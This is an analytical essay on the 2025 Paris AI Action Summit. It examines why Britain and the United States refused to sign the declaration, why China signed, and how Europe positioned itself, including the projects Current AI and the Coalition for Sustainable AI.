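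Probably no host could have persuaded the United States to sign this declaration, or one centred on AI risk, given what Vance said about safety and what the officials reportedly said about existential risk. The United States might well have signed a declaration that left out the environment, the UN and inclusion and dealt mostly with growth and jobs. France can be blamed for not trying this only if the signature was worth more than the themes it had spent months preparing. Even then, the signature would have contributed very little to an agreement on AI risk, because the text would have had even less to do with AI risk than the actual declaration did.

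A declaration about theft, misuse and military threats might have interested Vance, who wanted to stop adversaries from acquiring dangerous AI capabilities. But he was describing a threat from governments like China's, and Zhang seems unlikely to have signed a text written in those terms.

### The reasons London gave

Britain's explanation became more specific during 11 February. At first Downing Street said only that Britain "hadn't been able to agree all parts" of the declaration, according to an early version of the BBC's report. A spokesperson told Reuters that discussions were continuing. Later that day the government settled on its two complaints, about practical clarity on global governance and about national security. Tom Wells, a spokesman for Starmer, gave the same reasons to Adamson and Madhani.

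Britain also gave a vaguer explanation. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over 'opportunity and security' concerns* (2025) quoted a spokesman as saying that the declaration did not reflect Britain's "policy positions on opportunity and security". The reference to security matches the complaint about national security, but the government never explained what was wrong with the text on opportunity. Vance had also chosen the word "opportunity" for his theme.

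The British government gave the same explanation five months later. Lord Effingham, a member of the House of Lords, asked about the refusal on 7 July 2025, and Baroness Twycross, a minister at the culture department, replied by letter on 24 July. Twycross (2025) repeated both complaints almost word for word and added that the government still had an "ambition" to introduce AI legislation that fitted within a broader global approach to AI security. The letter shows that ministers still stood by their reasons, but it is not independent support for them, because Twycross was evidently working from the same agreed wording and the government had still not given an example of a passage it wanted to change.

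### Did Britain follow Washington?

Many people suspected that Britain refused because the United States did. The Times wrote that Downing Street "appears to have sided with Washington". Worldcrunch observed that nobody seemed to know why Britain had refused. A Downing Street spokesperson denied on the day that Britain was following the United States, telling the BBC, "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest."

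The order of events casts doubt on the denial. City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement* reported that the American objections were already public when Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, spoke to Politico on 10 February. Kyle said that Britain "was in negotiations" and engaging fully with the French, and described the United States as an "unignorable force". The next day, both countries refused to sign. The prime minister's spokesperson then told journalists that the government was "not aware of the US reasons or position". This may have been literally true, since Washington had given no official reasons, but it is hard to believe that British officials had no idea what the Americans thought.

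Britain also had a motive to turn down the French declaration, since doing so was an easy way to avoid annoying Trump. He had just decided to impose tariffs on steel and aluminium, which would affect British exports, and the BBC understood that the British government would not immediately retaliate because it wanted to stay on good terms with his administration.

The British government's stated reasons were also weak. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute could not work out what in the text the government disagreed with. He told The Times that ministers had said only a week earlier that they wanted AI to be used responsibly and in line with society's values and ethics. The declaration asks for roughly the same thing. It is also not obvious why a lack of detail should have stopped Britain from signing, since governments often sign vague declarations, and Canada and Japan, which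 have their own AI safety institutes, signed this one.

Some evidence suggests that Britain was not simply following the United States. In defending its refusal to sign the declaration, the government cited the sustainability coalition and the cybersecurity statement that Britain had backed in Paris. The environment was reportedly one of the subjects that put the Americans off, so a government trying to copy Washington would have had a reason to stay out of the coalition. But these side agreements attracted far less attention than the declaration, and Britain could join them without visibly breaking with the United States on the main text. Britain's support for them shows that it did not share all the American objections, but does not rule out that the American decision influenced its own.

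The UK government joined a coalition on sustainable AI the same day it refused to sign the declaration, so it probably did not refuse because of environmental concerns, an explanation popular with British industry. Tim Flagg, the chief executive of the trade body UKAI, welcomed the refusal and linked it to the difficulty of balancing environmental responsibility with the industry's growing need for energy.

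Kyle also took positions that week that the Trump administration was unlikely to welcome. According to The Times, he promised that Britain would not soften its online safety rules to please Washington, and that it would go ahead with mandatory testing of AI models, including those of American companies. These policies would matter much more to American firms than a British signature in Paris would. But promises of future legislation are easy to make, and the Twycross letter shows that the AI legislation was still only an ambition in July.

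A few days after the summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The change appears to support the official explanation, since the government had just complained about the lack of national security in the declaration, and it seems unlikely that officials chose the new name only after the summit. On the day of the refusal, however, the prime minister's spokesman said that Britain was "continuing to support the work of our AI Safety Institute" and gave no hint that the name would change.

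The renaming fits the rival explanation just as well. Vance had mocked "hand-wringing about safety", and CSIS reported widespread rumours during the summit that the American institute would soon drop "safety" from its name too. A British government that wanted its institute to keep working with American officials and companies had a reason to choose a word they preferred. The new name is evidence of a real shift in British policy towards security, but it is unclear how much of that shift was meant to suit Washington.

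Britain probably declined both because its officials found the text thin and because the United States had refused to sign. Herbie Bradley, who had worked at the British institute, had suggested refusing the week before, also largely because the text was thin. But had the United States signed, Britain would have been the only G7 member outside a declaration that praised Britain's own summit, and it is difficult to imagine Starmer choosing that over two paragraphs he found unclear. The American refusal made the British one much less conspicuous, and perhaps made signing the riskier choice. Nobody outside the government can check this explanation, and a leaked memo could easily disprove it.

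Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, told the BBC that by declining to sign, the government risked "undercutting its hard-won credibility" on safe and trustworthy AI. Matt Warman, a former digital minister who had become a director of UKAI, thought Britain was right to seek American investment. But he told The Times that the failure to agree on wording was likely a sign of more disagreements to come.

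### Why one edit would not have satisfied both

Law Gazette wrote that the two governments had refused "apparently for contrary reasons", and CSIS called the reasons "very different". If the press reports about Washington are right and London meant what it said, France would have had to remove language from the declaration to satisfy the Americans, mainly on inclusion, the environment and multilateral bodies, and add language to satisfy the British.

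Some of the additions Britain wanted would have made the declaration harder for the United States to accept. The signatories would have had to say which institutions should do what to give practical clarity on global governance, and naming the UN would have added to the multilateral content that the Americans reportedly disliked. Britain might have preferred to give a larger role to AI safety institutes, but the Trump administration had not sent its own institute's staff to the summit, and most of the countries France was trying to include had no such institute.

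Britain and the United States were closest on national security, but even there they may have wanted different things. Vance spoke about protecting American technology from adversaries, while Britain's complaint was about "the challenge AI poses" to national security, which could include the severe risks discussed at Bletchley Park. A paragraph on those risks might have won over Britain without offending China, but it would not have met the reported American objections to the rest of the text.

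The significance of Britain's refusal depends on whether its stated reasons were the real ones. If Britain was really waiting to see what the United States did, the edits Washington wanted would probably have led both countries to sign, and Britain would have dropped its complaints about clarity and security. But if the stated reasons were real, Britain declined partly because the declaration contained too little about severe dangers from AI. In that case, its refusal is no evidence that stronger content on AI risk would have driven signatories away, and France lost at least one by leaving that content out.

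## Why China signed and what it gave up by signing

China said in a May 2024 joint statement with France that it was willing to attend the Paris summit. Joe Biden was still president then, so China's decision to take part was not a response to Trump, although its choice of envoy may have been.

### Zhang Guoqing in Paris

That envoy, Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, belongs to the Communist Party's Politburo and oversees industry, information technology and workplace safety. Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit* (2025) reports that he had spent much of the previous year inspecting robot makers, car plants and other factories, and describes him as seeing AI mainly as a way to upgrade manufacturing. His rank suggests that Beijing took the summit seriously, but he was not a specialist in the dangers of frontier AI.

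Zhang spoke on 10 February, the day before Vance. *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that he asked other countries to develop AI for good, cooperate on innovation, share the benefits more widely and improve global governance. He said China wanted to "safeguard security", but neither that report nor *China calls for common development, security in field of AI* (2025), from the state broadcaster CGTN, mentions catastrophic risks or loss of control. Zhang also invited software developers to a conference in Shanghai later that month, and everyone to the World AI Conference there in the summer.

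He met Macron at the Élysée Palace the same day. According to Xinhua, Macron thanked Xi for sending a special representative, said that France "firmly upholds strategic autonomy", and offered closer dialogue with China on peace and global challenges. "Strategic autonomy" is Macron's usual term for a Europe that can act without depending on other powers. Chinese officials like to quote it because it implies some distance from Washington.

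The Élysée does not seem to have published its own account of the conversation. The closest French official source, a weekly bulletin from the French Treasury's Beijing office (DG Trésor, 2025), covers Zhang's speech and China's signature but not the meeting. The account of Macron's words therefore relies on the Chinese version, which is believable given his remark to an Indian outlet about wanting to "depend on no one". But he meant China as well as the United States. Xinhua's summary puts autonomy and cooperation with China in a single sentence, which makes Macron sound a little closer to Beijing than he did in his interviews.

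### Beijing's case for signing

China's position on AI governance goes back to the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, a few weeks before the Bletchley summit. *China pursues AI to benefit all*, a China Daily article (Cao, 2025), summarised it as a call for countries to cooperate on preventing risks and to write norms and standards by broad consensus, so that AI is secure, controllable and fair. The initiative also supports testing AI systems according to their level of risk.

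The second part of the case is about poorer countries. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-led resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, with more than 140 states in support. According to DG Trésor, Zhang called in Paris for developing countries to be represented in global AI governance and for the benefits of AI to be distributed fairly.

China also argues that AI governance should be open to every state, whatever its political system. Asked about Vance's speech the day after the summit, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China opposed "drawing lines along ideological difference, overstretching the concept of national security, or politicizing trade" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025*, 2025). The obvious targets were American restrictions on chip exports and attempts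 to keep China out of Western AI projects.

In 2024 the United States and its partners set up an international network of AI safety institutes, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) noted that they had left China out from the start. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, by someone who attended several side events, reported that the Chinese delegation saw this as Western governments standardising the tests for advanced models among themselves and creating rules that China had no part in writing. China's complaint has some force because an agreement about dangerous models needs China, even though China has its own reasons for complaining.

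Beijing's preference for universal forums is also convenient, because nearly 200 governments are unlikely to agree on strict limits for the few companies that build frontier models. China does not always insist on the UN, however. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which it launched in July 2026 with 29 founding members, is outside the UN system, as China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) pointed out.

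### What the signature cost

On 7 February another foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, said China hoped to exchange views and build consensus at the summit, advance the UN's Global Digital Compact, and see other countries at the 2025 World AI Conference. The Paris declaration reaffirms the compact's two main AI proposals and lists the conference among the events its signatories look forward to. China got everything it had publicly asked for, but both passages were already in the draft of 30 January, so Lin may well have known what the text contained when he described China's hopes.

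Guo slightly overstated the credit that the final text gave his government. He said that the summit "spoke highly of China's effort" to get the capacity-building resolution adopted. Individual delegates may have praised it, but the declaration only acknowledges "the United Nations General Assembly Resolutions", without naming China or any particular resolution. The plural presumably also covers an American-led AI resolution from March 2024. Guo was right that the declaration presents the Shanghai conference as an AI "milestone".

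The human rights language, which looks like China's largest concession, was not new. The Bletchley declaration, which China had also signed, refers to the protection of human rights, and so does the Global Digital Compact that Lin wanted to advance. Chinese diplomats also tend to treat economic development as a human right, which makes "human rights based" AI easier for them to accept. No institution would check whether China's use of AI for surveillance or censorship was compatible with the phrase, so accepting it at most gave China's critics another sentence to quote.

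The declaration's clause favouring open models probably helped China by giving Chinese companies good publicity. Guo said that China favoured open-source AI, and DeepSeek had just shown how much attention an open Chinese model could attract. The condition "in compliance with countries frameworks" let China keep its 2023 rules on generative AI unchanged. According to a Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, those rules require companies to assess their systems before release, mainly to keep out politically sensitive content.

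The restriction to civil uses mattered more, because China does refuse to sign non-binding texts on military AI. In September 2024, almost 100 countries attended a summit in Seoul on AI in the armed forces, which produced a non-binding "Blueprint for Action" to keep the key decisions about nuclear weapons with humans rather than AI. Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that China did not sign. At a later summit on military AI, 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, but China and the United States did not, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

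These refusals suggest that Beijing reads non-binding texts before deciding whether to sign them. China might have refused to sign the Paris text if it had included a paragraph on military AI, but the organisers did not have to make a special concession to leave one out, because the earlier AI summits had also excluded military uses.

Overall, China gave up almost nothing by signing.

### The split in Chinese media

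When a reporter asked Guo about the United States' refusal to sign, he repeated China's general position and did not mention the United States by name. The Chinese government delegation was also fairly low-key in Paris, according to the Geopolitechs notes.

State media were less restrained. Cao opened the China Daily article with the American absence from a "collective pledge" and quoted analysts who thought the absence made Xi's initiative more relevant. The article attributes an "America first" approach to Vance but never mentions that Britain also refused to sign, which makes the United States appear to stand alone against everyone else. CGTN did mention Britain, in *Why won't U.S., UK sign AI pact despite criticism* (2025). In Global Times' *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025), Shen Yi, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, blamed a "hegemonic mentality"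 for disrupting cooperation on AI.

Chinese editors did not have to distort much. China had signed and the United States had not, a contrast that even DG Trésor remarked on, and Vance's speech gave them most of the material they needed.

### China's answer to the AI safety institutes

While Vance and Zhang were at the Grand Palais on 11 February, Chinese researchers presented the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) at an official side event, describing it as China's equivalent of an AI safety institute. The association brings together existing organisations. Singer and colleagues name Tsinghua University, whose address and telephone number the association uses, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and two research bodies connected to the industry ministry. One of these bodies, the China Center for Information Industry Development, had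 done little work on AI, and Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to represent industry.

The organisation is less impressive than its members, who include Andrew Yao, the only Chinese winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. In 2024 Yao told an audience in Shanghai that AI was like a new species far more powerful than humans, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated." Another member, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had warned the UN Security Council about the risk of human extinction from AI.

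The British and American institutes have their own staff and test frontier models themselves. The British one began with about £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. CnAISDA had no dedicated staff, budget or laboratory when Singer and colleagues studied it in June 2025. Some of its members test models, but the association does not. The Geopolitechs notes described it as a loose network without a secretariat. Canada, France and India also built their institutes out of existing organisations, but CnAISDA is unusual in how far it was designed for foreigners. Its website was only in English in June 2025, and its name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese.

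In Paris the association presented a document with six proposals, which Singer and colleagues reprint. It goes much further on AI risk than the declaration China signed that day. It calls for scientists and governments to agree on red lines, to be able to stop dangerous models from spreading or operating, and to set "early warning thresholds" for systems that might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". The Chinese version is slightly weaker on the last point because it asks for early warning of such systems but does not mention thresholds. The association, which has Chinese government support, still raised the risk of extinction in Paris, though the summit's own text did not mention it.

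It is unclear how far the document represents the government. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by the same team as the Carnegie study, reports that an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, has confirmed that the state backs CnAISDA. But backing an association is much easier than adopting its proposals. Singer and colleagues thought the government's main motive was probably to take part in international discussions, and that the experts' concern about catastrophe was sincere.

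CnAISDA's record since then is thin. In July 2025 it hosted panels with foreign experts at the World AI Conference, and Chinese companies renewed a set of safety commitments under its name. The original commitments, which seventeen companies made in December 2024, closely resemble those from the Seoul summit. DeepSeek was one of the seventeen but did not join the renewal. Zhipu had signed the Seoul commitments themselves, and MiniMax and 01.AI joined it around the time of the Paris summit. The organisers added the two names to a website without announcing it. AI Frontiers reported in October 2025 that none of the three companies had fulfilled the Seoul commitments.

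The most substantial technical work came from a CnAISDA member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory. In July 2025, the laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a framework for managing frontier risks, along with tests of Chinese and foreign models. The laboratory ran the tests with software from the British institute. This is a modest example of Chinese and Western researchers converging on methods without an agreement between their governments.

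CnAISDA may also be losing its diplomatic role. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued that the new world organisation in Shanghai would replace CnAISDA as China's main channel abroad. But the association was still active in July 2026, when it organised a closed-door discussion of frontier AI and critical infrastructure in Shanghai, according to the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

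### Fu Ying and Yoshua Bengio

The association's best-known advocate in Paris was Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs. On 10 February she joined Bengio, who had led the International AI Safety Report, on a Tony Blair Institute panel on the science of AI safety. Her research centre at Tsinghua, the Center for International Security and Strategy, published an account of what she said, *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025).

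Fu discussed the risks of using today's AI systems, the risks of the technology's future development, and geopolitical interference. She recalled meeting Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, in Beijing in 2019. She had told them that humans could keep AI under control if the United States and China worked together, but that if countries stayed at odds and used advanced AI against each other, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand." In Paris she said that few people now saw much promise in such cooperation, and she blamed years of American efforts to block China's technological progress.

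This history is one-sided, as one would expect from a retired Chinese diplomat. Governments in both countries have treated AI as a contest, and American officials would say that their export controls were a response to China's military plans. But Fu's remarks rule out the simplest explanation for the weak declaration, which is that nobody on the Chinese side was willing to discuss AI risk. She praised Bengio's report and openly mentioned loss of control. She and Bengio disagreed about open models. Bengio worried that criminals or terrorists could misuse them. Fu was more worried about the secrecy of some large companies, and she thought that openness made flaws easier to find, a point Bengio accepted.

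### Cheap or consistent?

China may have signed because doing so let it side with Europe at America's expense while giving up little. It took on no obligations, sent a more senior official than it had to Bletchley, and had its media contrast its own cooperation with the American refusal. Xinhua's emphasis on strategic autonomy also fits this explanation. Beijing could have anticipated the opportunity, because it was publicly known some days before the summit that the United States might refuse to sign.

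On the other reading, China signed in Paris for the same reasons it signed at Bletchley. It wants a place in every important discussion of AI and has been making the same arguments since October 2023. The United States and Britain also signed at Bletchley, so China could not have been trying to embarrass either of them there. In Paris, Fu cited the Bletchley signature as evidence of China's attitude.

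The second reading better explains why China signed, though the first accounts for the publicity. China had agreed to attend long before the split and liked most of the text, so it would probably have signed even if Vance had signed too. According to the Geopolitechs notes, his attack on European regulation shocked some Chinese participants, who had assumed that the United States and the EU agreed about AI safety. They were not the officials who decided whether to sign, but their surprise is weak evidence against a long-planned manoeuvre. Most of them also doubted that the transatlantic quarrel would lead to much cooperation between China and the EU.

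China had also signed the Bletchley declaration, but its signature in Paris does not show that it still supported that text, because the Paris declaration omitted Bletchley's warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models. China also took part in the Seoul summit without joining the ministerial statement there, in which governments promised to work on thresholds for severe risks. China may have been consistent mainly in avoiding commitments, since it signed the two statements of general principles and stayed out of the more specific one.

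China's behaviour in New Delhi a year later helps only a little in choosing between the readings. IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), from an American think tank, found China "noticeably more muted" there than in Paris, with fewer announcements and a smaller delegation led by a vice minister. If China had made an effort in Paris mainly to court Europe, it would have had less reason to make one in India. In New Delhi the American delegation rejected global governance of AI, which gave China another chance to present itself as the cooperative power, but China largely did not take it. The summit also fell during the Chinese New Year holiday, which may explain the small delegation better than either reading.

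Records of when Beijing approved the Paris text would be much better evidence. If Chinese officials had agreed to sign before they expected an American refusal, the refusal cannot have been their reason. It would also help to know whether they asked France for changes and whether they would have accepted a paragraph on catastrophic risk. Without such records, the best test is whether China signs a text that places demands on Chinese companies, such as letting outsiders test their strongest models, at a summit where the United States also signs.

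## Whether Europe acted as a broker, a competitor or the leader of a third group

China signed France's summit declaration, but the United States did not. Some observers thought Europe could hardly have brought the two countries together because it was competing with both. Others thought the missing American signature mattered less than it seemed, since dozens of countries had agreed to cooperate on AI without the United States.

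In the CSIS analysis, Laura Caroli came close to calling Europe a competitor. She saw "major power plays" in Paris, a sign that AI had become a source of rivalry between states instead of a reason to cooperate. She also thought Macron had used the summit to present France as Europe's leader in AI. GZERO Media's *France puts the AI in laissez-faire* similarly judged that France cared more about attracting investment than about leading Europe's approach to regulation. Neither discussed mediation directly, but their criticism supports the argument that Europe lacked the standing to act as a broker.

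### What a broker needs

A broker normally needs both rivals to accept it in that role. Having something to offer them or withhold from them helps. The broker also should not be competing with them for what they are negotiating over.

Some brokers have succeeded without power over the two sides or without neutrality between them. Algeria had little power over either Washington or Tehran when it carried terms between them in the hostage crisis, and Norway had little over Israel or the Palestine Liberation Organization when it hosted their secret talks in 1993. The United States was far from neutral when it helped Egypt and Israel towards a peace treaty at Camp David in 1978, since it was much closer to Israel and wanted to limit Soviet influence in the region. It could still mediate because it had a great deal of aid to offer both countries and no claim of its own to the Sinai, the territory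 Egypt wanted back.

Europe was not equally acceptable to both sides. China seems to have been comfortable with France, with which it had issued a joint declaration on AI governance in 2024, and Zhang met Macron in Paris. American officials were warier. Vance used part of his speech to attack EU rules and did not stay for von der Leyen's speech, which immediately followed his. Caroli thought his departure symbolized the distance between the EU and the United States on AI policy, and found it odd because von der Leyen also emphasized action and optimism. Vance had other business in Paris, so his leaving proves little by itself. More importantly, both governments accepted Europe as a host, but neither is known to have asked France or the EU to act as a go-between by carrying a message about AI to the other.

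Europe had more bargaining power than its critics tend to admit. The EU is a market of 450 million people with a single set of AI rules, which foreign companies must follow to sell there. Vance's complaints about European regulation suggest that American companies could not ignore it. Europe also had leverage over China, because the Dutch company ASML was the only firm selling the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it needed a Dutch licence to export them.

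European leaders would have struggled to turn any of this into a deal between Washington and Beijing. The Dutch government, not Macron or von der Leyen, controls the export licences, and it had already restricted sales to China under American pressure. Closing the European market to American AI would have hurt European businesses too, and threatening to do so would probably have made Washington less willing to talk. No European leader is known to have proposed such a trade in Paris. Macron and von der Leyen both promised simpler rules, which Washington wanted, without publicly asking for anything in return. They had good domestic reasons to do so, since European start-ups complain about the same rules, but leaders trying hard to broker an agreement might have saved the offer for the negotiations.

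### Europe's own place in the race

Europe looks weakest on the last requirement, having no rival stake. Macron closed the first day of the summit by announcing €109 billion in private investment in French AI, from French and foreign investors. He said this matched the big recent announcements in the United States, presumably Stargate, once the sizes of the two countries were taken into account. Trump, "a good friend" across the ocean, was telling people to "drill, baby, drill", he said, but in France there was no need to drill and it was "just 'plug, baby, plug'". He said that France, which gets most of its power from nuclear energy, had exported 90 terawatt-hours of electricity the year before and had 35 sites ready for data centres.

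Macron also urged European companies to buy European AI, saying that American, Chinese and Indian companies already bought their own countries' products. He called for simpler regulation and promised to treat data centres as France had treated the rebuilding of Notre-Dame cathedral, with one person in charge, streamlined procedures and a deadline. He said investors should choose Europe and France for AI, and that this was "exactly what this summit is about".

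A speech to investors is not a fair basis for judging all of French diplomacy. Macron said in the same speech that he and the other leaders would return the next day to "smart regulation" and the public interest, and courting investors does not prevent a host from negotiating. Still, he chose to describe the summit's purpose that way while the American and Chinese delegations were in Paris.

Von der Leyen addressed the leaders themselves the next day (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*). She began by calling the meeting the third summit on AI safety, then spent most of her time on what she called Europe's place in the global race. She mentioned the United States and China once, as the two countries that people say have already pulled ahead. She disagreed, saying that the race was only beginning and that "global leadership is still up for grabs".

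She then announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI in Europe. Companies and investors had already pledged €150 billion of this through a separate initiative, and the EU planned to add €50 billion. According to the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025), the total included a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", computing centres large enough to develop the most complex models. Von der Leyen compared them to CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva where scientists from many countries share a particle accelerator.

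A stake like this could undermine even a broker acting in good faith. Suppose a European host had proposed that nobody train models beyond a certain size until better safety tests existed. The limit would have held back American and Chinese companies first and given Europe time to build its gigafactories. Officials in Washington and Beijing would have had reason to question the host's motives, even if its concern about the danger was sincere.

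Europe was not much of a competitor in frontier AI. Macron told CNN shortly before the summit that Europe was not in the race, but by 10 February he was telling investors "we are back in the race now". The shift reflected his audience more than any change in Europe's position. Von der Leyen mostly emphasized adoption, meaning the use of AI in factories, hospitals and other parts of the economy, and said this was where Europe could truly lead. An agreement to make frontier models safer would not threaten that plan and might even help it, because many European companies would be using American or Chinese models. The planned gigafactories are harder to reconcile with neutrality, though none existed in February 2025.

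Defenders of France can reply that hosts always want something for themselves. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister in 2023, openly wanted to make Britain the home of global AI safety regulation, and he had a large AI industry to promote, yet the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration at his summit that year.

This is a good defence of France as a convener, but it gives less support to the idea of Europe as a broker, because Britain was not acting as one. The two hosts also had different aims. Sunak wanted Britain to be known for AI safety, so he needed a successful agreement on it, while Macron wanted investment and had his €109 billion whether or not Vance signed. Some of that money came from governments and firms outside the US-China rivalry, including a planned €30–50 billion from the United Arab Emirates and €20 billion from Brookfield, a Canadian investment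 company.

France kept competing after the summit. In November 2025 it held another AI event at the Grand Palais. Science|Business described the event as the latest sign that France wanted to develop homegrown models instead of relying on American and Chinese ones. Macron again made simpler regulation a priority. A week earlier, at a Berlin summit on digital sovereignty, German chancellor Friedrich Merz had called for "radical simplification" of European rules.

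The critics are right that Europe was poorly placed to broker a deal in February 2025. The United States did not want it to mediate, and European leaders were publicly trying to win business from the countries they would have had to reconcile. The critics' case is weaker if they mean that Europe can never broker a deal. A German or French government could keep investing in AI and still carry messages between Washington and Beijing on, for example, how to handle an accident with a frontier model, an issue on which Europe has no competing claim.

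### The case for a third group

Martin Tisné, Macron's envoy for public interest AI, gave the clearest statement of the third-group view. He also ran the AI Collaborative, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropy. He told Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, that countries other than the United States and China are "more in the same boat" than they think. On this view, the summit succeeded because it gathered those countries and gave them something to do together. The signatories included India, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Brazil and seven African states.

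Two people interviewed for New America's *An Inside Look into the Paris AI Summit* (2025) were also encouraged by who had signed. Faisal Lalani of the Global Center on AI Governance was pleasantly surprised that more governments had not joined the United States and Britain in refusing to sign. Lalani saw "a real opportunity to build cohesion where there has been fragmentation" and thought Western countries might learn from others how to combine innovation with regulation. Laura Kupe, who helped host an official side event, said South Africa, India, Brazil and Nigeria could become "key architects" of AI.

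Lalani said, however, that the partnership would last only if later declarations dealt with specific problems in these countries and included more commitments that the countries had proposed themselves. The countries would also need a share of power in global institutions in proportion to their populations. Nicolás Grossman, a colleague at the same centre, was more disappointed. Grossman's main conclusion was that the summit had missed its chance to deal with the deep global inequalities AI was contributing to. Because Grossman also wants poorer countries included, this criticism is awkward for anyone who thinks Paris succeeded by including them.

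The list of signatories is a poor guide to whether a third group exists, because it includes China and signing did not commit anyone to work together. Some European officials also did not seem eager to lead a new coalition. They told CSIS that they were considering calling for an end to AI summits so that governments could concentrate on the UN and other existing forums.

A better test is what the countries did together afterwards. Two projects from the summit had enough members and ambition to count. Current AI is a grant-making foundation, and the Coalition for Sustainable AI is a network concerned with the environment.

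### Current AI

Current AI is a non-profit foundation that pays for AI "public goods", such as data and software that anyone can use. Its launch announcement, *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025), described it as a $400 million investment. Kahn called the money an "initial endowment" and reported a target of $2.5 billion over five years.

The foundation set out to widen access to data in fields such as health care, education and the media, to support open standards and tools, and to pay for ways to audit AI systems and hold their makers to account. Tisné told Kahn that data, more than computing power, was the bottleneck for public interest projects. Governments hold a lot of useful data that outsiders cannot easily get, and they could collect more that private companies cannot. Tisné also favoured small models built for particular tasks, which use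 less energy and which he thought developers could deploy more safely.

Nine governments, five of them European, were partners at Current AI's launch: Chile, Finland, France, Germany, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria, Slovenia and Switzerland. The Paris declaration lists the same governments as founders of the public interest platform, except that it has India in place of Switzerland. Japan, Canada, South Korea and Brazil are on neither list. The large non-European democracies that would make a third group appear substantial had therefore mostly stayed out of its best-funded project. Japan's one visible link was the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI.

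The foundation was also surprisingly American. Its seven "core partners" were the French government and six organizations that were American or part of an American philanthropy: Google, Salesforce, the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations, and Tisné's AI Collaborative. This makes Current AI a strange example of countries managing without the United States, although it does not put Washington in charge, and a foundation can accept Google's money without following its instructions.

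European leaders also linked Current AI to their own effort to catch up in AI. In the launch announcement, Macron said that it would help to develop "our own AI ecosystems in France and Europe" as well as innovation elsewhere. Von der Leyen introduced her support for the project by saying that Europe's cooperative style of AI could appeal to partners in the Global South. Europe may have been looking for both partners and customers in countries such as Kenya. That need not be bad for Kenya if it gets useful tools from the arrangement.

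By July 2026 the foundation had done some work but paid out very little. *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that France had put in €100 million to start it and that total commitments had passed $400 million, roughly the figure announced seventeen months earlier. If the five-year plan began at the summit, more than a quarter of the time had passed and Current AI had commitments for about a sixth of the planned money. Its first grants, to four groups, totaled $3.2 million, less than 1 percent of the amount committed.

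New foundations often start slowly because they must hire staff and choose whom to fund. Grants also exclude any money Current AI spent on its own products, and it may have paid out more in the autumn. But calling the money an "endowment" in February 2025 overstated what seems to have been largely a set of promises.

Current AI's most visible product is Alpha Chat, an experimental chatbot. Current AI and open-source volunteers built it in seven weeks, according to *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot*, from EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne. It is the first step in a year-long project to assemble an AI product entirely from open components. The chatbot does not pretend to be a person or try to keep people talking. It shows users how much time and energy they have used and lets them delete all their data with one click.

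Alpha Chat runs on Apertus, a language model developed by EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. Apertus is unusually open because its makers published the training data and methods as well as the model. Current AI chose it after an outside evaluation of the available open models. This is the best example so far of what a third group could do, since Swiss public institutions made a model and an international foundation based a public service on it, without needing permission from an American or Chinese company. But Apertus is not a frontier model, and Alpha Chat is a prototype, still far from the "public option" that Ayah Bdeir, Current AI's chief executive, has compared to the World Wide Web.

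### The Coalition for Sustainable AI

France, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI on the second day of the summit. It aims to reduce AI's environmental damage and to promote uses of AI that help the environment. UNEP (2025) reported over 100 partners, including eleven countries, while the French Ecology Ministry's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) reported 91 partners and ten countries on the same day.

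The Coalition for Sustainable AI has since grown to about 220 members, mostly companies, research bodies and associations, with 23 countries and international organisations as supporters, according to its 2026 presentation. The coalition's *Members & Supporters* names fourteen governments. Nine are European, including Britain's, and the others are those of Chile, India, Kenya, Morocco and South Korea. This list matches the third group that Tisné described better than Current AI's does, though Japan, Canada and Brazil are missing from both.

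Neither the American nor the Chinese government supports the coalition, but companies from both countries belong to it, including the American chip designer Nvidia and Baidu, one of China's largest AI developers. The subject probably made this easy, because a company can join a network on energy efficiency without revealing anything about its strongest models, and saving electricity also saves money.

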